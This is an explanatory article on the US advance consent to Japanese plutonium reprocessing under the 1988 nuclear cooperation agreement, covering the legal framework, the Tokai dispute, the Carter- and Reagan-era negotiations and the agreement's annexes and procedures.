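# Programmatic reprocessing consent in the 1988 US–Japan nuclear cooperation agreement

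## Why did Japan need American permission to reprocess its own spent fuel?

Japan owned its spent fuel, but the United States had supplied much of it, and the United States supplies nuclear fuel on the condition that nobody reprocesses it without American consent. Reprocessing means chemically separating plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. Until 1988, American officials decided on each Japanese request separately. The nuclear cooperation agreement of that year, which sets the terms on which the two countries trade nuclear fuel and reactors for peaceful use, gave American consent in advance for a whole programme. This advance consent is the agreement's most contested feature.

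### From uranium to separated plutonium

Natural uranium is poor fuel for most reactors. Only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the rest is uranium-238, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, usually to a few per cent for power stations. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more is classed as highly enriched, and at still higher levels it can be used in bombs.

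Inside the reactor, uranium-235 atoms split and give off heat, while some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. When operators remove the fuel after a few years, it is still mostly uranium, with a little plutonium. The fragments of the split atoms make it so radioactive that people can work with it only from behind heavy shielding.

A country can store this spent fuel and eventually bury it, or reprocess it to recover the plutonium. The plutonium can go into MOX fuel, a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides for ordinary reactors, or into breeder reactors, which in theory make more plutonium than they consume. Breeders appealed to planners who feared that cheap uranium would run out. As of 2021, no country had built a breeder fit for commercial use, though Japan, China, France, India and Russia all reprocessed fuel.

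Separated plutonium can also be used in a weapon. While plutonium is still in spent fuel, the fuel's radiation protects it, and anyone who wanted it would first need a reprocessing plant. Separation removes that protection. Turning the plutonium into MOX fuel restores only a little of the protection, because fresh MOX is not highly radioactive and chemists can extract the plutonium fairly simply.

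The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world, aims to detect the diversion of low-enriched uranium within a year, of plutonium still in spent fuel within three months, and of separated plutonium within one month. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb, according to the definition quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says advanced weapons programmes can make a bomb with as little as 3.5 kilograms. Civilian stocks of separated plutonium stood at about 316 tons worldwide in 2020, or more than 30,000 significant quantities.

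### How the consent right follows the material

Washington has no general veto over reprocessing in Japan. Its right attaches to particular material, by origin.

When a Japanese power company buys enriched uranium from the United States under the *Agreement for Cooperation Concerning Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (1987), the US government notifies Japan of the transfer in writing, and Japan confirms in writing that it will hold the uranium subject to the agreement. Plutonium forms in the fuel as the company burns it. The US right of consent covers that plutonium too, although it was neither made in the United States nor shipped from there. Japan needs US agreement to reprocess the fuel, and to store the separated plutonium or send it abroad.

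The United States can also have a consent right because it supplied the reactor. US agreements generally restrict the reprocessing of American material and of foreign material used in American-supplied facilities, according to *What the New U.S.–South Korea Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Means* (Kim and Hibbs, 2015). Under the Japanese agreement, if even one major component, such as a pressure vessel or a primary coolant pump, came from the United States under the agreement, the consent right covers plutonium from any uranium the reactor burns.

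When a reactor with no American equipment uses both American uranium and uranium from elsewhere, the governments calculate what share of the resulting plutonium is subject to US consent. If a third of the uranium that produced the plutonium was American, a third of the plutonium is subject to consent. They repeat the calculation if that plutonium is reused as reactor fuel and produces more.

Kim and Hibbs note that Japan had been reprocessing spent fuel at Tokai since 1977, in a plant based on French technology. Japan and the United States still had to negotiate over the plant's operation under their earlier cooperation agreement of 1968, because the fuel going into it was of US origin. The United Nations Treaty Series includes a record of those talks.

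A Japanese company using entirely non-American fuel in an entirely non-American reactor would therefore not need American permission to reprocess it. It might well need permission from another supplier, since other governments can hold equivalent rights, sometimes over the same material. When these rights overlap, the 1987 text allows the United States and Japan to agree to let that third government exercise the right. On paper, Japan also has the same right over Japanese material in the United States.

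Nuclear material remains subject to the agreement until it goes abroad with proper consent, until the IAEA determines that it is used up, too diluted to matter or practically irrecoverable, or until both governments agree to release it.

### The two layers of American law

Congress wrote the consent requirement into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs American nuclear exports, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 tightened its rules considerably.

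Section 123 deals with the framework. Before American companies can export a reactor or its fuel, the United States must have an agreement with the buyer's government, which people in the field call a 123 agreement. Such an agreement authorises cooperation but does not guarantee that any will take place, as Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a partner without nuclear weapons has to accept nine conditions. It must:

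1. keep safeguards on the American items, and on any plutonium made with them, for as long as it holds them, even if the agreement ends;
2. accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, as a condition of continued supply;
3. use none of the material for explosives or any other military purpose;
4. give the material back on request if it explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA;
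5. pass nothing to unauthorised persons or to other countries without US consent;
6. guard the material adequately;
7. obtain US approval before reprocessing or enriching the material, or altering plutonium and other sensitive material in form;
8. store separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in places that the United States has approved in advance;
9. apply all these conditions to anything it builds with sensitive American technology.

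The condition on reprocessing gives the United States its veto. The conditions on transfer and storage mattered almost as much to Japan, because Japanese utilities sent spent fuel to Europe and the plutonium recovered from it had to be stored.

The President submits a 123 agreement to Congress for 30 days and then another 60 days of continuous session. An ordinary agreement can then take effect unless Congress enacts a resolution against it.

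Section 131 applies later, when a partner wants to do something that needs approval. The statute calls such an approval a subsequent arrangement. GAO's *B-230201* (1988), a legal opinion from Congress's audit office, describes subsequent arrangements as the specific contracts, approvals and authorisations needed to implement an agreement.

The Secretary of Energy handles the request. Under the U.S. Code the Secretary needs the concurrence of the Secretary of State and must consult the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports. The Secretary of Energy then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, together with a written finding that the arrangement will not be "inimical to the common defense and security". At least 15 days must pass before it takes effect. If any of the officials involved thinks that the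 arrangement might contribute significantly to proliferation, the State Department first writes an unclassified assessment, for which it has 60 days. (In 1988 that task belonged to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which no longer exists.)

Before approving reprocessing, the Secretary of Energy must also send a report with the reasons for approval to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, then wait for 15 days of continuous session. Congress can object during this period, but the committees do not have to vote. The same steps apply to sending fuel to a third country for reprocessing, and to any later transfer of more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium.

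The Secretaries of Energy and State must also judge that the approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation, giving most weight to timely warning. Timely warning means the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country concerned could turn the material into a bomb. A Senate report on the 1978 law measured this by whether enough time would remain for "an adequate diplomatic response".

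The test is weaker for older plants. If a plant had processed power-reactor fuel before 10 March 1978, or had received US approval to do so, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions. Tokai, running since 1977, seems to qualify. Any plant Japan built later would have to pass the full test.

The law restricts reprocessing but does not ban it. Congress added a clause to section 131 stating that it did not intend to prohibit, "permanently or unconditionally", the reprocessing of US-supplied fuel that a foreign nation owns. However, the statute treats ownership and permission separately, so Japan still needed US permission to reprocess fuel it owned.

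### Why inspections do not replace consent

American consent is separate from IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the agency uses to try to detect diversion. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of Japan's nuclear activities, wherever the material came from, and they apply whether or not the United States consents to reprocessing. For example, French uranium in a Japanese-built reactor is subject to inspection even where the United States has no rights over it.

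An IAEA inspector can report that plutonium is missing but cannot forbid a country to separate it. The agency also cannot tell a government how to guard its stocks. Each state is responsible for protecting them against theft, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* points out, and the IAEA helps only when asked. This is one reason the American conditions include a separate one on physical security.

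The IAEA's target for detection should roughly match the time needed to convert diverted material into bomb components, assuming the state has already made and tested the non-nuclear parts, according to the agency glossary quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Taken literally, this target would be met even if inspectors discovered a diversion on the last day of the conversion time, when diplomats would have no time left to respond. The American test requires warning well before that day.

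A country can also pass every inspection and still build up a large stock of separated plutonium, along with the plants and trained people to handle it. Inspection was never meant to prevent this. Such a country has a latent capability, meaning that it could build a nuclear explosive fairly quickly but has not done so. In their review of the Japanese agreement, the State and Energy Departments acknowledged that Japan already had enough nuclear material for an explosive device and had, or could obtain, much of the technology, although it would still need some equipment from abroad. The consent requirement gives Washington a say over how far such a capability grows, because American officials can refuse a request even when nobody suspects cheating.

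### One shipment under each kind of consent

A Japanese utility might want the British plant at Sellafield to reprocess a cargo of US-origin spent fuel and return the plutonium. In this example, the cargo contains 80 kilograms of plutonium, or ten significant quantities.

In 1985 the utility needs case-by-case approval, a separate US decision on each request. After Tokyo asks Washington, the departments consult, a notice goes into the Federal Register, a report goes to the two committees, and the waiting periods run. If nobody objects, the fuel is shipped to Sellafield, which separates the plutonium. Returning the plutonium to Japan requires the same procedure again, because 80 kilograms is far above the 500-gram limit. US officials must write a second report and make a second judgment about proliferation risk. By then, different people may hold office and relations with Japan may have changed.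 Officials could refuse the return, and the utility would have paid for plutonium it could not bring home.

In 1990 the same cargo moves under programmatic consent, which the United States gives once, in advance, for a whole programme of reprocessing, storage and transfers. This is also called advance, blanket or comprehensive consent. The reactor and Sellafield are both on lists attached to the 1987 texts, so the United States has already agreed to the reprocessing. It has also approved the plutonium's return in advance. Japan notifies the United States of the transfer before the ship leaves or as soon as possible afterwards, and sends another notice describing the transport arrangements before the plutonium comes back. US officials make no new judgment about timely warning, and there is no waiting period in Congress. The United States can suspend its consent only in exceptional circumstances.

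Japanese shipments went through the slower procedure for about a decade. The first subsequent arrangement under the 1978 law concerned a Japanese request to ship spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. The Department of Energy sent the request to Congress that August. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the two countries kept making similar arrangements until the new agreement replaced them in 1988.

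## Why did the United States agree to approve Japan's reprocessing in advance?

By the early 1980s the United States wanted a new nuclear agreement with Japan but had no way to force one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required the President to renegotiate older agreements to its stricter standard, but Japan's agreement ran until 2003 and Japan was in no hurry. The United States offered advance consent in exchange for a new agreement. The Reagan administration could offer this fairly easily because it had decided to stop opposing reprocessing in advanced countries it considered no proliferation risk. Officials under President Carter had argued for four years over whether to make such exceptions.

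### From borrowed fuel to a veto

Japan had very little bargaining power at first. Under its November 1955 agreement with the United States, it could borrow a few kilograms of enriched uranium for research reactors, and it had to return the fuel when the agreement expired after five years. A second agreement, in 1958, also covered power reactors, but American fuel could be reprocessed only in plants that the US Atomic Energy Commission ran or accepted. This history comes from *Study on the Effect of the U.S. Non-proliferation Policy* (2014), a review by Yamamura, Suda and colleagues for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. The agency succeeded the corporation that built the Tokai plant, so it is hardly neutral, but the review draws heavily on declassified files from both countries.

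The 1968 agreement let Japanese companies own nuclear fuel. It also allowed reprocessing in Japan for the first time, but only if the two governments jointly determined that safeguards would be effective at the plant. Japanese negotiators disliked this condition. The Americans replied that they only wanted to keep the right to judge whether inspection would work, and both sides treated the question as a technical one.

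That changed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In November 1976, when the Tokai reprocessing plant was nearly ready to start, the Ford administration asked Japan for talks on the joint determination. The clause requiring that determination was about inspections, but it now gave Washington a say over whether Japan should separate plutonium at all.

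### The dispute over Tokai

Jimmy Carter had campaigned on the danger of plutonium. In April 1977 he deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and pressed other countries to hold back. Two months earlier, an American arms control official had told a Japanese diplomat that, contrary to common belief, plutonium from ordinary power reactors would work in a weapon, according to a cable reported in The Japan Times' *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977* (2013). Japanese officials thought this use was unlikely because it was so inefficient. They saw reprocessing as an energy issue. The American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, recalled Prime Minister Fukuda calling it a matter of "life or death", according to Costello (2003) in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

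Japan also objected to unequal treatment. West Germany, which like Japan had renounced nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), was already reprocessing, and the United States had no equivalent veto over the members of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body. Tokyo wanted to end the difference by starting the Tokai plant, while Carter's officials wanted to persuade the Europeans to stop reprocessing. The Europeans refused even to negotiate, and by May the new policy had achieved nothing abroad and was meeting resistance in Congress. This gave the administration a reason to make a deal with Japan, the one close ally willing to discuss the matter.

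The Americans first proposed a technical solution called co-processing, in which the plant extracts plutonium mixed with uranium and never produces it in pure form. A joint team spent about a week at Tokai and compared some 15 ways of running the plant. It estimated that most of the modified processes would delay the Japanese reactors waiting for the plutonium by five to 14 years, and that the added cost ranged from $240 million to $2.2 billion. In several of the processes, operators could easily have switched back to making pure plutonium. The team's report also recorded an American view that Japan could reduce these delays and costs, but the American engineers agreed that co-processing had serious problems.

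Mansfield, a former senator whom Carter trusted, cabled Washington in July to urge a quick compromise. Smith, Holbrooke and Nye write in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (1977) that he called Tokai the most critical issue between the two countries, and that Carter had him tell Fukuda that the President would be personally involved. The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003) credits Mansfield with changing Carter's mind. Yamamura and colleagues give the engineers at least as much credit. Their account seems more accurate, since Carter was still resisting concessions in late August, well after the cable.

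In the last round of talks, in Tokyo, the remaining dispute was over one word. The Americans wanted Japan to convert Tokai to co-processing after two years "unless" both governments agreed that the method was ineffective, so Japan would have needed American agreement to avoid conversion. Japan would promise to convert only "if" both agreed that it was effective, which would let Japan prevent conversion by withholding its agreement. Carter's permission to accept "if" reached his negotiator, Gerard Smith, on the final morning.

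The settlement of September 1977 allowed Tokai to reprocess up to 99 tonnes of US-origin fuel over two years. Japan in turn postponed:

- a plant to convert the plutonium into oxide for fuel, on which it had already paid a West German firm $5 million;
- any major step towards a second, much larger reprocessing plant;
- a decision on using plutonium in ordinary power reactors.

Japan also declared that it shared the American view of plutonium as "a serious proliferation danger", according to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. This was useful to Washington. India wanted to start its own plant at Tarapur, and American diplomats soon told it that even Japan was holding back.

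Still, Carter had set out to stop reprocessing everywhere and had ended by licensing a Japanese plant. Tokai never did convert to co-processing.

### The argument inside the Carter administration

For years the United States had approved Japanese shipments of spent fuel to Britain and France one at a time, on a form called the MB-10. The 1978 Act made this procedure stricter. Mansfield wrote that Japan would have to repeat a "rather embarrassing process" for each shipment. He also warned of "another major confrontation" if the United States ever refused to let Japan bring its plutonium home from Europe.

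Japan also had money at stake. American officials noted that it had agreed to pay 27 per cent of the construction costs of the new European reprocessing plants and would face heavy penalties if it could not send them American fuel.

By 1979 Gerard Smith, Carter's representative on non-proliferation, wanted to give Japan more leeway. The declassified papers behind the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) record the debate he started. In 1979 he told Japan's science minister, Iwazo Kaneko, that he understood the wish for approvals "suitable to an industrial operation". In the spring of 1980 he proposed in writing "batch or generic authorizations" that would last for years and lapse only after a material breach.

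Smith reasoned that Japan and Western Europe would keep working with plutonium even if the United States objected. They already saw the United States as an unreliable supplier, and American influence over their programmes was shrinking. The United States also needed their help to impose safeguards and export controls on riskier countries, so he thought a quarrel over reprocessing would do more harm than good. He thought a second Japanese plant would set no precedent because Tokai was already separating plutonium. When colleagues called this discriminatory, he answered that American policy had always discriminated, and that the alternatives were to export nothing or to treat "Iraq and Libya like Japan and Germany". Richard Holbrooke, who ran East Asian policy at the State Department, backed him and warned of a "fissure" in relations with Japan.

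Smith had many opponents. Robert Gallucci, on the State Department's planning staff, attacked the premise that breeder reactors were inevitable. He wrote that a single fuel load for a breeder would hold enough plutonium for hundreds of weapons, and that dropping the 1977 policy would damage American credibility. Gus Speth, who chaired the White House's environmental council, wanted to refuse approval for any reprocessing that allies had committed to after 1977, because he thought safeguards did not work for plutonium. Leon Billings and Berl Bernhard, advisers to Secretary of State Edmund Muskie, suspected Smith of concealing how far he meant to go. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, asked what the United States would get in return.

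Gerald Oplinger of the National Security Council staff wrote the most detailed rebuttal. He argued that the United States did have leverage. It controlled virtually all the fuel for the proposed second Japanese plant and more than half the fuel that might go to the new French and British plants, so strict use of its consent rights could make all these plants poor investments. If they were built, he expected a surplus of several hundred tons of plutonium by 2000. He also doubted that allied governments, as distinct from their nuclear bureaucracies, thought the issue urgent.

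The critics had better evidence about Japan's need for plutonium. Smith's own files contained a forecast that Japan would have more plutonium than it needed by 1990. In 1980 a draft report from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute concluded that Tokai alone could supply Japan's research reactors and that a second plant was unnecessary. When Smith sounded out Atsuhiko Yatabe, the Foreign Ministry's senior nuclear official, Yatabe said that the second plant "simply had to be pursued", but he could not promise that it would produce only as much plutonium as Japan could use.

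The case is less clear on leverage. Oplinger was probably right about the legal power, but Carter had been unwilling to use it against Tokai in 1977, when the plant at issue was smaller and his policy was new. So a threat to block a later plant would not have been very convincing.

Carter allowed Smith to hold exploratory talks but noted that he might not want to go forward with the proposals. Carter then lost the November 1980 election. In its final week, his administration let Tokai process another 50 tonnes, enough to keep the plant running.

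### Reagan's offer and the long negotiation

Reagan's officials mostly agreed with Smith. In a July 1981 policy statement, the administration said that the United States would not hinder civil reprocessing or breeder reactors in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where they posed no proliferation risk. That October the two governments agreed that Tokai could run at its full design capacity, 210 tonnes a year, while they worked out a lasting arrangement. Mansfield, whom Reagan had kept on as ambassador, called the American restrictions a "thorn in the Japanese side" that Washington should remove completely. Senator John Glenn, a leading advocate of the 1978 Act, opposed making an exception for Japan. Both views appear in the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Japan Negotiations over Reprocessing, Plutonium Use* (2019).

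Reagan made the decision formal on 4 June 1982, when he signed a secret directive, the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 39* (1982), under which the United States would offer Japan an "advance consent arrangement" for certain reprocessing, transfers and uses of plutonium. Takeda's *米国の対外原子力政策における同盟国の役割* (2016), a study of the allies' role in American nuclear policy, treats the directive as the point at which programmatic consent became official policy. Japan's science minister visited Washington the same month, and both sides said they hoped to finish quickly.

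The negotiations took more than four years. The Americans would give advance consent only as part of a new agreement that met the 1978 standard. Japan wanted the consent alone, in an executive arrangement that would not need parliamentary approval. It saw no reason to accept tighter controls required by an American law when the existing agreement had two decades left. Ten rounds of talks between August 1982 and September 1984 made no progress. Meanwhile, Tokai's permission was due to expire at the end of 1984, and the governments had to keep extending it, eventually to the end of 1987.

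Japan gave way in 1985. Its diplomats listened to the American proposals in May and July without committing themselves, and in November they began negotiating a complete new agreement. The hardest questions were:

- whether the United States could suspend its consent on national security grounds;
- whether plants not yet built would be covered automatically;
- what safeguards would apply to Japanese material in the United States;
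- whether Japan would get terms equal to Euratom's;
- how plutonium would travel from Europe.

The negotiators reached agreement in January 1987, after 16 rounds of talks. *U.S. and Japan Reach Agreement to Update Nuclear Reprocessing Pact*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, said that "blanket consent" would replace the old restrictions and give Japan more autonomy. Japan then had 32 commercial reactors, which generated about 26 per cent of its electricity.

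Parts of the US government still objected. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Reagan in July 1987 that it opposed the agreement, partly because the consent would cover future plants for which nobody had yet worked out safeguards. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, reportedly complained in an April 1987 memorandum that Japan was getting decades of consent with no limit on the amount of plutonium or its purpose. The memorandum is known from a later letter to Glenn, signed by Weinberger's former assistant secretary Richard Perle and others. The State and Energy Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had taken part in the talks, supported the agreement. Mansfield signed it for the United States in Tokyo on 4 November 1987.

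### Which American motives mattered most?

As of 2017 the internal record of Reagan's negotiation was still classified, so there is less evidence of his administration's motives than of Carter's. Much of it comes from public statements and later interviews.

The wish to update the old agreement is the easiest motive to verify, because the negotiators acted on it. They could have given Japan its consent in 1982 but chose to hold out for a new agreement. Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries had accepted revised terms, but most other partners were refusing, so the negotiators had reason to hold out. This motive explains the form and timing of the bargain, but not why Washington was willing to offer advance consent, which Carter had never agreed to give.

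The best-supported answer is that the United States wanted to be a reliable supplier again. Reagan said in a 1981 statement that the country had to re-establish itself as a predictable partner, and Smith had argued the same from inside the previous administration. Yamamura and colleagues also put this reason first among their explanations.

Supporters of the agreement also argued in the Senate in 1988 that without it Japan would buy its fuel elsewhere and the United States would lose what influence it had. This seems to have been more a future risk than a present one. Japan had bought almost all its enriched uranium from the United States until the 1970s, and the embassy in Tokyo reported that Japan depended too much on American enrichment and reactor parts to risk being cut off. In 2014, more than 70 per cent of Japan's enriched uranium and of its plutonium was still subject to American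 rights.

Other suppliers had changed their position. Australia gave Japan advance consent to reprocess in 1982, and Canada did so in 1983. But much of their uranium passed through American enrichment plants on its way to Japan, so reprocessing it still required American approval, which had become the remaining obstacle.

Alliance politics clearly influenced the decisions of 1977. The State Department briefing paper *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility* later described "significant strains" and a highly emotional public debate in Japan. There is less evidence that alliance politics influenced the negotiation of 1982 to 1987. The Cold War made Japan more valuable as an ally, and a deputy secretary of energy said that the agreement would strengthen relations, but neither fact shows that officials made concessions on nuclear policy for the sake of the alliance.

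Trust in Japan was necessary, but it does little to explain the change of policy. A 1974 intelligence estimate judged that Japan was keeping the option of nuclear weapons open and could make them within a few years. The CIA and the State Department's analysts thought Japan was highly unlikely to make them unless American security guarantees collapsed and a serious new threat appeared. Notes exchanged at the signing listed Japan's support for the NPT, export controls and IAEA safeguards. Without that record, the administration could hardly have defended the agreement. But Carter's officials had not accused Japan of wanting a bomb either. They worried about surplus plutonium and the example for other countries. Reagan's officials were willing to set that example because they thought they could limit advance approval to a few advanced allies.

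### What Washington got in return

Smith had hoped to tie consent to specific research projects, delay the use of plutonium in ordinary reactors, and store any excess under international control. Reagan's negotiators got none of this, but they did get the controls the 1978 Act required, including rights over storage and high enrichment, physical protection standards, and coverage of plutonium from American-supplied reactors. They also got a say in how Japan shipped plutonium from Europe and how inspectors would safeguard its future plants.

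Agreeing on basic safeguards concepts before the plants existed was valuable because these concepts then limited what Japan could negotiate with the IAEA. American officials also hoped that a deal with a major nuclear power would persuade Euratom to negotiate. It did not, and the American agreement with Euratom lapsed for a time before a new one took effect in 1996.

Yamamura and colleagues call the outcome a win for both sides but think Japan's gains outweighed the new restrictions. They point out that Glenn, who had helped write the stricter law, wanted to keep the old agreement in force until 2003. He was willing to accept its weaker controls so that the United States could keep deciding on each reprocessing request separately.

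### Japan's account

Japanese accounts start with energy security. Japan has little fuel of its own, and the oil crisis of 1973 made its planners think of nuclear power as a nearly domestic source. Reprocessing would get more energy from imported uranium. The policy was sincere and had been in every national nuclear plan since 1956. But energy security is a weaker argument for needing large amounts of plutonium in the 1980s, because Japan's own research institute had doubts and uranium prices fell as orders for new reactors dwindled.

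Japan's desire for equal treatment with Europe also mattered, although Japanese officials did not want every country treated equally. In 1977 Ryukichi Imai, an adviser to the Foreign Ministry, proposed confining plutonium work to the United States, the Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan. Yatabe later suggested that the Western democracies agree on a common policy and apply it to countries outside their group. Thomas Pickering, an American assistant secretary of state, was uneasy about such a "blatantly discriminatory" approach.

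Predictability is the most persuasive of the three reasons. Japanese companies were investing in plants meant to run for decades, but the permissions they relied on lasted a year or covered one cargo. American policy had also shifted from encouragement under Nixon to opposition under Carter and back again under Reagan. Advance consent took routine decisions away from future presidents and congressional committees. This proved valuable in 1993, when the Clinton administration announced that the United States did not encourage civil use of plutonium but would maintain its existing commitments to Japan and Western Europe.

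## What does the 1988 consent allow, and what can stop it?

Japan can reprocess American-origin fuel, store the plutonium and bring plutonium back from Europe without seeking US approval each time, as long as the work takes place at plants on agreed lists. It can add new Japanese plants to those lists by giving notice. The United States can suspend the consent only in an emergency, such as Japan leaving the NPT, and not merely because a president opposes reprocessing.

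These rules are set out in two agreements, each with agreed minutes that record how the two governments understand particular clauses. The main agreement has 16 articles. The Implementing Agreement, which has three articles and five annexes, contains the consent. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's non-proliferation pocketbook reprints all these texts in Japanese, and GAO reproduced the Implementing Agreement in English in its 1988 opinion.

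### How the consent fits into the agreement

Three articles of the main text, the *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America*, give the United States its veto. Article 3 lets Japan store separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in a facility that both governments agree to. Article 4 lets it send American-origin material abroad only "if the parties agree". Article 5 sets the same condition for reprocessing and for most other ways of altering plutonium or spent fuel "in form or content", such as making MOX fuel or cutting up used fuel for examination.

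Under these articles alone, Japan would still have had to ask Washington each time. But in Article 11, the two governments promise to make separate arrangements that provide the necessary agreement on a "long-term, predictable and reliable basis", and to carry them out in good faith. The arrangements must be consistent with preventing proliferation and with each country's national security interests.

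The Implementing Agreement is the arrangement that Article 11 calls for. In its first article, the parties "hereby agree" to a list of activities. Legally, this clause is the entire programmatic consent. By signing, the two governments gave, once and in advance, the agreement that Articles 3, 4 and 5 require.

The veto therefore remains in the main agreement. If the United States suspended its consent, Japan would again have to ask for each approval, and this would require no amendment. Japan also has some protection, because failure to comply with Article 11 is a breach of the agreement. If the United States refused to honour the arrangements, Japan would have the right to end cooperation.

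### What Japan may do without the consent

Article 5 allows Japan to burn American-origin plutonium in a reactor without American approval. Japan needs American agreement only for the earlier steps of separating the plutonium and making it into fuel.

Enrichment is also outside the programmatic consent. Article 6 allows Japan to enrich American-origin uranium to less than 20 per cent uranium-235. Japan needs American agreement to go higher, and the United States has not promised to give that agreement in advance, because Article 11 does not cover Article 6. Associated Press (2018) correctly reported that the pact had allowed Japan to extract plutonium and enrich uranium, but the two permissions have different legal bases. If the United States suspended its consent to reprocessing, Japan could still enrich uranium to below 20 per cent.

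Article 8 bars Japan from using the material in a nuclear explosive device, for research on such a device or for any military purpose. The agreed minutes also ban "peaceful" nuclear explosions, and according to the Japanese pocketbook, fuel for nuclear submarines would count as military use.

Japan also got no American help with reprocessing. Article 2 of the agreement excludes sensitive nuclear technology, including unpublished know-how for building or running reprocessing and enrichment plants.

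### What the Implementing Agreement approves

Article 1 of the Implementing Agreement approves:

- reprocessing and fuel fabrication at plants listed in Annex 1;
- storage of separated plutonium at sites listed in Annex 1 or Annex 2;
- shipment of spent fuel from any listed site to an Annex 1 plant abroad, which in 1988 meant Sellafield in Britain or La Hague in France;
- return of the recovered plutonium to Japan, in shipments of at least 2 kilograms;
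- export of unused natural and low-enriched uranium to countries that the two governments name, but not for making highly enriched uranium;
- small-scale work with plutonium and highly enriched uranium at other designated sites, within yearly limits.

Most of this depends on the lists. In 1988 they contained the following sites.

| List | Sites in 1988 | What the listing allows |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 1 | Reprocessing plants at Tokai (210 tonnes of fuel a year), Sellafield (1,200) and La Hague (1,600); a Japanese laboratory for breeder fuel; a plutonium conversion plant; a MOX fuel plant | Reprocessing, fuel fabrication and storage |
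| Annex 2 | The Fugen heavy-water reactor; the Joyo experimental breeder; two ordinary power reactors, Mihama 1 and Tsuruga 1; three research assemblies | Storage of plutonium; shipment of spent fuel |
| Annex 3 | 33 power reactors and the reactor of the nuclear ship Mutsu | Shipment of spent fuel |
| Annex 4 | Planned or unfinished sites, including the Rokkasho reprocessing plant (800 tonnes), a larger MOX plant, the Monju breeder and 16 ordinary power reactors | Nothing until Japan moves the site to another list |

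For example, a power company might send spent fuel from its Takahama station, listed in Annex 3, to the Tokai reprocessing plant. Tokai separates the plutonium, the conversion plant turns it into oxide powder, the MOX plant makes fuel from it, and the Fugen reactor burns the fuel. American officials do not have to approve any of these steps. Nor do they have to approve shipments between the plants, because inside Japan the recipient needs authorisation only from the Japanese government.

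Under paragraph 4 of Article 1, the consent applies only where the recovered plutonium is, or will be, at a listed or designated site, unless the two governments agree otherwise in writing. Before the company could store and burn fresh MOX fuel at the Takahama power station, Japan would have to move the station to Annex 2.

The annexes give the capacity of each plant, but the text does not limit the total amount of plutonium that Japan may separate or store at the listed plants, or require Japan to show that it needs the plutonium. Weinberger's reported complaint about unlimited quantities was therefore correct. Article 8 rules out weapons and other military uses, so he was only partly right that there was no limit on purpose. Within peaceful use, Japan can choose between breeders, ordinary reactors and storage.

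### How Japan adds a plant

Rokkasho was the most important plant on the planned list, with nearly four times the capacity of Tokai. To bring a planned plant under the consent, Japan sends the United States a written notice with the name of the owner or operator, the plant's location and capacity, the type of nuclear material, the work the plant will do and the approximate date when material will arrive. Japan must also state that it has agreed safeguards arrangements for the plant with the IAEA and that it will maintain adequate physical protection.

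The United States then has 30 days to acknowledge the notice. Its reply may only confirm receipt, so American officials cannot use this step to reject the plant or add conditions. Under the agreed minutes, neither government can change the procedure without the other's agreement.

The United States has more influence earlier, before Japan moves a plant from Annex 4 to Annex 1. The two governments must first agree on a "safeguards concept", an outline of how inspectors will monitor the plant. Japan must then confirm in its notice that the arrangement with the IAEA follows that concept. If a similar plant is already in Annex 1, Japan can instead confirm that inspectors will use essentially the same methods. The agreed minutes also require an accepted concept for Monju and for other reactors whose design calls for new inspection methods.

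The governments settled some concepts in notes they exchanged when they concluded the agreement, and left others for later.

The United States could probably delay a plant by refusing to agree on a safeguards concept, but the text makes an open-ended refusal hard to defend. Both governments must try to develop the concept as soon as possible so that the plant does not open late. If they have agreed on a concept but the IAEA cannot apply it, Japan can list the plant provisionally, provided both governments are satisfied with the interim inspections. The United States can therefore object that inspection would be inadequate, but it has no right to object that Japan does not need the plant.

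Japan needs American agreement to add any plant outside Japan to Annex 1. Britain and France are listed there because the American and Japanese governments both agreed to include them.

### Bringing plutonium home

The transport rules are much more detailed. Before each shipment of plutonium from Europe, Japan must notify the United States in writing, describe the security measures and state that these measures follow the guidelines in Annex 5.

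The original guidelines covered only plutonium shipments by air. A dedicated cargo aircraft would fly from Britain or France over the North Pole, or by another route that avoided natural disasters and civil disorder. It would carry armed guards and hold the plutonium in casks built to survive a crash. When GAO wrote its opinion in February 1988, nobody had yet designed the casks or settled the route.

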